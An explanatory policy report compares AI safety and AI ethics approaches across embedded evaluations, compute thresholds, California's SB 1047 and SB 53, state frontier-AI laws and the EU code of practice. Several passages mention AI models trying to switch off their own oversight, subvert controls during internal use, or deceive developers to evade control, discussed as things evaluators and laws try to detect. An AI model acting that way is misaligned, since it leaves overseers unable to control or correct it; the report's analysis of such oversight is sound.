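Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public. One limit concerns information from OpenAI staff. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

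Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce had already acknowledged in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

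These assessments focus almost entirely on AI safety topics. OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and with safeguards during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success, and Goodfire will monitor and debug training. At Anthropic, METR has studied misalignment and the automation of AI research. Ethics researchers also care about manipulation, one of Transluce's topics, but none of the tasks OpenAI set for its four assessors covers discrimination, labour or surveillance.

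There is a practical reason for this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, presents embedding as a way to study risks that depend on what happens inside the developer. It recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic or OpenAI would not see an employer unfairly reject a job applicant.

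That reason does not apply to every harm that arises when people use a model. A developer may hold user complaints, records of conversations about suicide, and tests of how its model treats different groups. An evaluator with employee-like access could study all of these. The letter's five conditions would allow a company to invite an evaluator to do so but would not require it.

### Access and evidence

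A week after the letter, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The title is a simple objection to the whole approach, since an evaluator may see a great deal and still be unable to show that a system is safe. At a conference in October, Solaiman said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which most frontier companies do not release.

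A company might claim that its monitors would catch a model trying to switch off its own oversight. To get evidence for this, an evaluator would have to stage a number of attempts without warning the monitoring team and count how many the monitors caught. Reading the monitors' code and interviewing the people who wrote it would show only that they seem competent. Access makes the test possible, but someone still has to design it and publish a result that could embarrass the company.

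Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around specific claims. The developer states what it believes about its models, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove it. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI follow this pattern. One is whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use, and a single well-documented case would show that they have. Brundage and his co-authors asked for checkable claims in 2020, when outsiders had far fewer means of checking them. The method still leaves the choice of claims partly to the developer, so evaluators who test only the developer's claims may miss problems it has not thought of.

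Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the more basic complaint that METR cannot be a check on Anthropic at all. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. It is small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges made this case in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold. That disagreement suggests METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, but it gives METR no power over what Anthropic does next.

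Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have a regulator's backing, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's full report, but the published terms do not oblige OpenAI to act on the findings. A few American states have begun to write audit duties into law. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

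## Compute thresholds as a trigger for regulation

A law that requires audits has to specify which companies need one. Regulators cannot test every model, so they look for something they can measure easily and early. Since 2023 the European Union, the US government and California have set thresholds for compute, the amount of computation used in training. Many AI safety researchers like this approach, but many of the systems that AI ethics researchers study are trained with far less compute than the thresholds.

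### Why regulators count computation

To build an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can copy them once they are public. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, so their owner can refuse to let someone use them.

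*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is useful to governments regulating AI. A company training a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts. Officials can count the chips and calculate how much computing they can do. They also have few suppliers to watch, because one company makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. US export controls on chips rely on the same fact.

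Regulators can also learn a model's training compute early. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers plan expensive training runs in detail and can estimate the compute before they start. Tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until the model exists.

Sastry and colleagues were a group of 19 that included staff of OpenAI and GovAI, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Diane Coyle. They differed widely on which policies were desirable. None listed an affiliation with DAIR, Data & Society or the Ada Lovelace Institute, so the group varied more in profession than in whether its members came from AI ethics or AI safety.

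### How to estimate training compute

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a standard language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

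Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips running at half its top speed for about six weeks would perform nearly four times as many operations as the EU's main threshold, but well under half as many as the American thresholds.

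| Limit (FLOP) | Rule | Effect of exceeding it | Meta's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | The model normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video | Above |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Above |
| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | The developer had to report to the government | Below |
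| 10^26 | California's frontier AI law | The model counts as a frontier model | Below |

Whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on what its developer counts. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

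Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud companies could check developers' compute reports against their own records without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat compute as an indirect measure of danger. They argue that models trained with more compute usually predict better, that models that predict better can usually do more, and that models that can do more can usually cause more harm, because people can misuse them in more ways and more people rely on them. Each of these connections is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else linked compute to danger, the correlation between compute and danger would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

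They therefore want to use a threshold only to select which models get a closer look. A company whose model exceeds it would notify the regulator, test the model and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safeguards were needed. Similarly, US environmental regulators carry out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

The filter should also exclude small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, so the rules would apply to few universities. They found it hard to think of another measure as easy to calculate and as difficult to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute usually makes the whole model worse.

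The EU's law allows exceptions on both sides of its compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It must adjust the threshold when technological change makes this necessary.

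### Hooker's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought thresholds were likely to fail. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Small models were also improving fast. On one public leaderboard, the best daily scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. If this continued, a fixed threshold would miss more and more capable models.

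The US order's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, showed how hard it was to choose a number. The threshold was 10^23, and at least one model soon exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training material.

Hooker also objected to governments' priorities. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and reveal more of their training data, but these problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP. When she wrote, no model in use was known to exceed 10^26. She concluded that governments were concentrating on dangers future models might pose, and asked them to state which dangers they meant so that the public could judge. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from her employer, Cohere, drew on her essay and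 warned that thresholds could divert attention from near-term harms. Cohere had a commercial interest in AI rules, but high thresholds would have exempted small models like its own.

She proposed ranking models each year on several measures, possibly including compute, and examining the top 5–10%. The EU's definition of poverty risk is similarly relative: having less than 60% of the median income. Under her proposal, some models already in use would always get scrutiny, and regulators would have a predictable amount of work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models exceeding 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 exceeding 10^26, whereas a limit set relative to the largest model would keep the number fairly stable.

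Under a relative limit, however, a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be in the top tenth, because that would depend on what its competitors released. If the ranking included test scores, the regulator would also have to wait until the model was finished. Compute was attractive as a trigger partly because it avoided these two problems.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds were for and had described existing laws inaccurately. They agreed with her that compute was a crude measure of risk. Regulators can correct a false alarm, since a model above the limit gets a second, more careful assessment. But a dangerous model below the limit never reaches that assessment, so Hooker's evidence about small models is a serious problem even if the threshold is only a first filter. The EU can add a model that falls below the limit, but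 this helps only if someone notices that the model is dangerous.

The two sides did talk to each other. Hooker thanked Heim for comments on her essay, along with Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, and Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI.

### Reasoning at run time and cheaper training

When the EU drafted the AI Act, developers spent 90–99% of training compute on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, shows why that advice is now outdated.

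Companies now also train models to reason through problems at length, which can make them much more capable with little extra compute. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 77%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Part of the gain came from letting o1 spend longer on each answer. Compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon exceed the compute used for pre-training.

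The compute that a model uses while answering does not count towards any of the limits. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the EU's limit. Someone could have it attempt a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer without raising the total that counts under the law. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold rules and finds none that attach duties to run-time compute. It suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model did more work at run time. These figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold reduction would take a model from California's limit down to the EU's.

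Training also takes less compute than it used to. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the teacher's training does not count towards the student's total, although the student would be much weaker without it.

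Many developers also build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, about as many as Meta's model, but uses only 13 billion per token. *UberWeb* (2026) puts Trinity Large's training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about one twenty-ninth of the figure for Meta's model. Someone who put all 400 billion parameters into the formula would get 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was over the EU's limit. The smaller figure is closer to the number of operations the chips perform, but the model can still draw on what is stored in all 400 billion parameters. Hooker complained in 2024 that the rules did not explain how to count such models.

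Opinions differ on how strong the case for compute thresholds still is. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts them as a first draft for getting the leading companies to talk to the government, but not for rules that impose real costs on developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them because the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI also expects new abilities to keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most on compute. High training compute is therefore still a good reason to examine a model, though regulators can no longer safely ignore a model just because it used less.

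### What falls below the limits

Most of the systems in AI ethics research are far below any threshold, as a similar calculation shows. Suppose a face recognition program does 10 billion operations to process a photograph, and its developer trains it on 100 million photographs. Training takes about three times as many operations per photograph, so the total is 3 × 10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

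Software that scores welfare claims for fraud can be much smaller. Fitting a formula with 100 weights to a million old claims in 100 passes takes less than 10^11 FLOP, which a laptop can do in seconds. A tool that ranks job applicants can be just as simple.

How much harm a system does depends on how people use its output. Michigan's MIDAS system did so much damage because the state let it make serious accusations on a large scale. Lowering the compute threshold would not help, since a threshold low enough to cover a simple fraud score would also cover students' homework. The European Commission also excludes narrow systems from its rules on general-purpose models, however much compute they take. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech is exempt even if training it took 10^24 FLOP.

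Heim and Koessler accept that thresholds are the wrong tool for these cases. They want to address discrimination in education, hiring and public services through rules on how people use AI, and privacy and copyright through rules on all general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act contains rules of both kinds, and its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring do not depend on compute. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

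In principle, then, a threshold could be a neutral filter. A legislature could require companies to test every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP for discrimination as well as for help with weapons. The EU partly does this, since the European Commission includes risks to fundamental rights, alongside loss of control, among the systemic risks that companies must assess. There is also reason to test the largest models for bias, because more people are likely to use a more capable model and be affected by its biased answers.

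Using compute to choose which models to regulate prioritises addressing harms that grow with general ability. Someone designing a filter for discrimination would start with what a system decides and how many people it decides about. In practice, a compute threshold mainly serves AI safety, even when the duties it triggers are broader. An ethics researcher can reasonably support one in a country that also regulates automated decisions. Without such regulation, a threshold would do nothing for someone like Brian Russell, who went bankrupt after MIDAS wrongly accused him.

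### Energy, market power and public computing

AI ethics researchers have their own reasons to pay attention to compute. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs of large language models first. A model's training compute is a rough guide to those costs as well as to its abilities. Six weeks of training on a 25-megawatt cluster, as in the example of Meta's model, would use about 25 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. The EU already requires most developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption for regulators, although some open-source models are exempt.

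Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Google that running models, rather than training them, took about 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Run-time compute can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. People who worry about energy and people who worry about dangerous abilities therefore both have a reason to want governments to track run-time compute.

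The two camps find it harder to agree on market power. Having only a few chip makers and cloud companies makes AI development easier for a regulator to monitor, but people worried about corporate power see that concentration as the problem. Sastry and colleagues list greater concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from such governance.

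Some AI policy researchers discuss public computing, in which governments pay for researchers outside the largest companies to use powerful chips. This could let universities study large models independently and build useful ones that would not make a profit. But if many more organisations had enough chips to train an advanced model, regulators would have more places to watch, so a government might have to choose between wider access and simpler supervision.

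Compute thresholds could also be unfair to developers of multilingual models. Hooker points out that a model covering many languages tends to need more compute than a model covering one, because each additional language takes up some of the model's capacity. A fixed threshold could therefore impose extra duties on a developer who serves speakers of less common languages while exempting a rival whose English-only model is just as capable.

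## California's frontier AI law and the state laws that followed

Most hiring software and fraud detectors fall below every compute threshold, so a legislature that wants to regulate them needs a separate law. California's legislature has worked on both kinds of law since 2024. It has passed a frontier model law, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. California's broad bills against biased automated decisions have repeatedly stalled or been narrowed.

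### The case for a special law

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons for regulating the most capable models separately. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Once a model is in use, the developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards.

They therefore wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report what they were doing, and be able to enforce the standards. Their draft standards asked developers to assess each model's risks, let outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide whether to release it, and keep checking it afterwards. A regulator could penalise companies that broke the standards. A stronger option was to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one.

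The 24 authors included Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield and Sara Hooker, who published an essay against compute thresholds a year later. A note explains that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so being listed as an author doesn't mean someone wanted licences. The paper also calls for urgent action on the risks of current systems.

Licensing can protect large companies from competition. If an application costs $5 million in tests and legal fees, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 25%. Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations, which could make readers suspect that established companies wanted a barrier against newcomers. Legislators can exempt small developers, but then a small company with a dangerous model also escapes the rules, a tradeoff California's legislature faced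 twice.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have turned many of these ideas into law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also had to report safety incidents to a new state division within 72 hours.

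From 2028, the bill would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. That is close to a licence, although a private auditor would have issued it rather than the state. The committee's staff stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

Industry pressure weakened the bill that summer. According to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024), Wiener removed the criminal penalties after feedback from companies including Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047* criticizes the amended bill for dropping the new state division and no longer letting the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices alone.

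Senator Scott Wiener's office named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters. Google, Meta and the main business associations opposed it. Academics from seven University of California campuses also opposed it, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued against the bill in Fortune.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a risky setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data.

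Newsom's point about small models is a better argument for a wider law than for a veto, because the veto left the state examining no models. His point about use resembles the ethics camp's criticism of compute thresholds. But California also had no general law on the use of AI in critical decisions, and AB 2930, which would have created one, had died in the legislature four weeks before the veto. Newsom had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the month of the veto.

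### Which ethics and civil rights groups took a side

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, registered as "support if amended", but the amendment it wanted would have removed nearly everything the safety camp cared about. In its letter to the state senate, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) asked legislators to concentrate on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. It warned that vague rules would favour the richest companies and that the focus on catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us".

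The EFF borrowed an example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to show why developers cannot make a model safe by themselves. A phishing email can look like any other email, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. This reasoning applies less well to weapons, since instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in themselves.

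Alex Hanna, head of research at DAIR, told KQED that legislators had focused too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination (*How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*). She would have preferred them to consider banning face recognition in criminal investigations. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and economic inequality, saw "gaping holes" in California's rules but called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

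Other groups backed SB 1047 outright. Consumer Watchdog wrote a letter of support, and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The committee's lists of registered positions show how the coalition changed between SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53.

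| Organisation | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Encode Justice (youth group) | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | Not listed |
| SEIU California (trade union) | Support | Support |
| Latino Community Foundation | Support | Not listed |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support |
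| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed |
| TechEquity Action | Not listed | Support |
| Future of Life Institute | Not listed | Support |
| American Civil Liberties Union, DAIR, Data & Society, Algorithmic Justice League | Not listed | Not listed |

The best-known research institutes in AI ethics registered no position on either bill. This is only weak evidence that they were indifferent, since American charities face limits on lobbying and many national institutes ignore state bills. Hanna, for example, had a clear opinion even though DAIR registered no position. The ethics side of the coalition consisted mainly of unions, consumer groups and local privacy campaigners, whose regular work includes lobbying.

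### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li to lead a working group on frontier models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The three published their report, which Deborah Raji helped shape, in June 2025.

The group drew lessons from existing laws and from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies had known that smoking caused cancer and had hidden it, so the group wanted AI companies to disclose what they knew about their own risks. It also advised legislators to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. It recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them too.

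The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared the report with Wiener's new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
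- publish a summary of their risk assessments, including any role for outside evaluators, when they release a model;
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents too. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger, and it starts planning for CalCompute.

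Wiener took the working group's advice on disclosure and incident reports, and excluded risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere. But he used a threshold based on company size, which the group had cautioned against because a small company can build a powerful model. The group had also stressed independent evaluation, but late amendments removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. Further amendments removed protection for contractors, including outside auditors and testers, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

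SB 1047 would have required companies to prevent certain harms, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish their plans for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel". Anthropic supported it because it replaced technical mandates with disclosure. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, had given a reason to start with broad principles, since regulators knew too little about frontier AI to write good detailed rules. But they also wanted regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies applied those principles, because companies' incentives differ from the public's. California adopted the flexibility they recommended but little of the oversight.

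In 2024 the Chamber of Progress warned that SB 1047 would protect the biggest developers. SB 53's revenue threshold addressed the fear that regulation would entrench large companies. But in 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### What counts as a catastrophe

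SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how it happens. The risk must be foreseeable, and a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
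3. evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to screen mortgage applications, and the model wrongly rejects 20,000 Black applicants, who together lose $2 billion. This would not qualify, however large the loss, because the model did none of the three things. The developer's published framework would not have to mention discrimination.

The law defines reportable incidents narrowly, even for the risks that concern the safety camp. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report it only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. An earlier version of the bill covered some incidents before they caused harm, when a warning is most useful.

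### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it is the first law in the country to require independent safety audits.

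| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Revenue above which the strictest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
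| Registration with the state | Not required | Required | Required |

The New York legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offences. The final figures are $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the act for a year, then declared their support a month after the governor signed it, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026). New York may enforce its law more actively than California because it has a dedicated office to oversee developers. The attorney general also announced an enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

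Illinois restored the kind of duty that California had dropped. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois's auditors will check only whether each company complies with its own framework. If a company promises only "appropriate testing", almost any test will satisfy that promise. An annual audit therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless regulators or customers object to vague frameworks. It also gives auditors no reason to look for discrimination.

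California and New York both exempt the incident reports from public records laws, although California must publish an anonymised summary each year. Researchers and other developers will learn much less from a summary that names neither the company nor the model than they would from a public investigation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because companies offer the same models nationwide. That standard may not last, because the draft federal bill of June 2026 threatened all three laws with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. California's legislators had planned for a less drastic outcome by letting the state accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict as SB 53.

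### Colorado and the discrimination bills

Colorado's 2024 law applied to AI systems based on the decisions they helped to make, rather than their size. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it had taken effect.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) credits California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's earlier attempts with helping to inspire the Colorado law. Her bill AB 2930 would have required impact assessments and banned discriminatory AI in housing, finance, health care and other fields. On 15 August 2024, the day SB 1047 advanced, a committee restricted AB 2930 to employment, according to Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024). Bauer-Kahan then withdrew it.

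She tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. The bill would have required businesses and agencies to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, and to let them correct errors and appeal. She postponed it in the last hours of the session in which the legislature passed SB 53. Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) reported that she had revived it in August 2026 in a much narrower form. By 30 August it was awaiting a state senate vote, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026).

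Legislators did pass a more limited measure that summer, the No Robo Bosses Act. According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, it would stop employers from firing or disciplining someone based solely on an AI system's output.

### Whether transparency united the camps

Members of both camps joined the coalition supporting SB 53. Its registered supporters included Redwood Research, which works on controlling advanced AI, the Future of Life Institute, the state's main union federation and several privacy groups. SEIU California and TechEquity Action supported it while sponsoring AB 1018 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), so they evidently did not see the safety bill as a rival to their own.

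There is less evidence of help in the other direction. LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* names unions, consumer groups and a privacy coalition as supporters of AB 1018. Raji told the reporter it was "disappointing" that the bill was not a priority for people in AI policy. The article does not list every supporter, so some safety groups may have backed the bill quietly, but none was prominent enough to be mentioned.

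Rivalry between the camps still does not explain why one bill passed and the other stalled. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that approved SB 53 by ten votes to none, and Wiener voted for AB 1018 in committee. The bills differed far more in their opposition. Nine organisations, all business groups, registered opposition to SB 53 or asked for changes. AB 1018 had more than 70 opponents, including hospitals, venture capitalists and the policymaking body for California's courts, which estimated that the bill would cost the state up to $300 million a year.

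A law on frontier models regulates a handful of companies, several of which already published safety frameworks, while one on automated decisions covers every landlord, insurer, employer and court that uses a scoring tool. The latter also imposes heavier requirements. SB 53 makes a company publish its plans on a website. AB 1018 would also have required transparency, by giving a rejected tenant the right to an explanation, but it would have added the right to appeal the decision.

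Legislators could have combined the two by making frontier developers disclose how they test for discrimination as well as for catastrophic risk. This would have affected few additional companies, but it would not have helped people judged by smaller systems, who still needed a law like Colorado's. The statute that passed covers the safety camp's main concerns. Unions and campaigners supported it while they were still trying to pass laws of their own.

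## The risk list in the EU code of practice

California's legislators left discrimination out of their definition of catastrophic risk, but the European Union's legislators defined systemic risk more broadly. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, so the definition can cover the main concerns of both camps. The experts who turned the definition into detailed guidance had to decide which risks every company must assess, and their final list did not include discrimination.

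### What the code is for

The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by training compute, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It states these duties in a few lines, and the code of practice sets out, step by step, one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has to obey the Act.

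The dispute over discrimination concerns the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to apply to between five and 15 companies. A company that follows it first identifies the systemic risks of a new model. It then analyses each one, decides whether the danger is acceptable, and releases the model only if it is. Independent evaluators also test the model for those risks, with some exceptions. Risks that the company doesn't identify are neither analysed nor tested for, so the rules for identifying risks largely determine what the testing covers.

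### Who drafted it

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists them. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The eight vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford.

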